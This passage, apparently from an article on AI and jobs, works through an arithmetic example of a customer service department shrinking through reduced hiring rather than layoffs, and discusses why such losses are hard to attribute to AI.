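A company can shrink considerably without dismissing anyone, because people leave all the time. Suppose a customer service department has 1,000 employees, a fifth of them leave each year, and it normally hires 200 people to replace them. After it starts using AI, it hires only 120 a year:

1. After one year, it has 800 remaining employees and 120 new ones, or 920.
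2. After two years, it has 736 and 120, or 856.
3. After three years, it has about 685 and 120, or 805.

The department has lost 195 jobs, nearly a fifth of the total, without a layoff. These losses would not appear in a count of AI-attributed layoffs or, in many cases, in a survey of executives. They mainly hurt people who would have applied. Most of them will never know that the jobs existed, and beginners who miss out on a first job also lose the experience that better jobs require.

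OpenAI's plan to add 3,500 people doesn't show this either, because its headcount doesn't include jobs that its customers leave unfilled. Eighteen departments like the one above would together lose as many jobs in three years as OpenAI planned to add in nine months.

Reduced hiring is also harder to attribute to AI than a layoff is, because a company worried about the economy would do what this department did whether or not its software worked. The evidence for AI's role in the payroll records is that hiring fell most for beginners in the exposed occupations. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the analysis adjusts for education, remote work and the pandemic boom.
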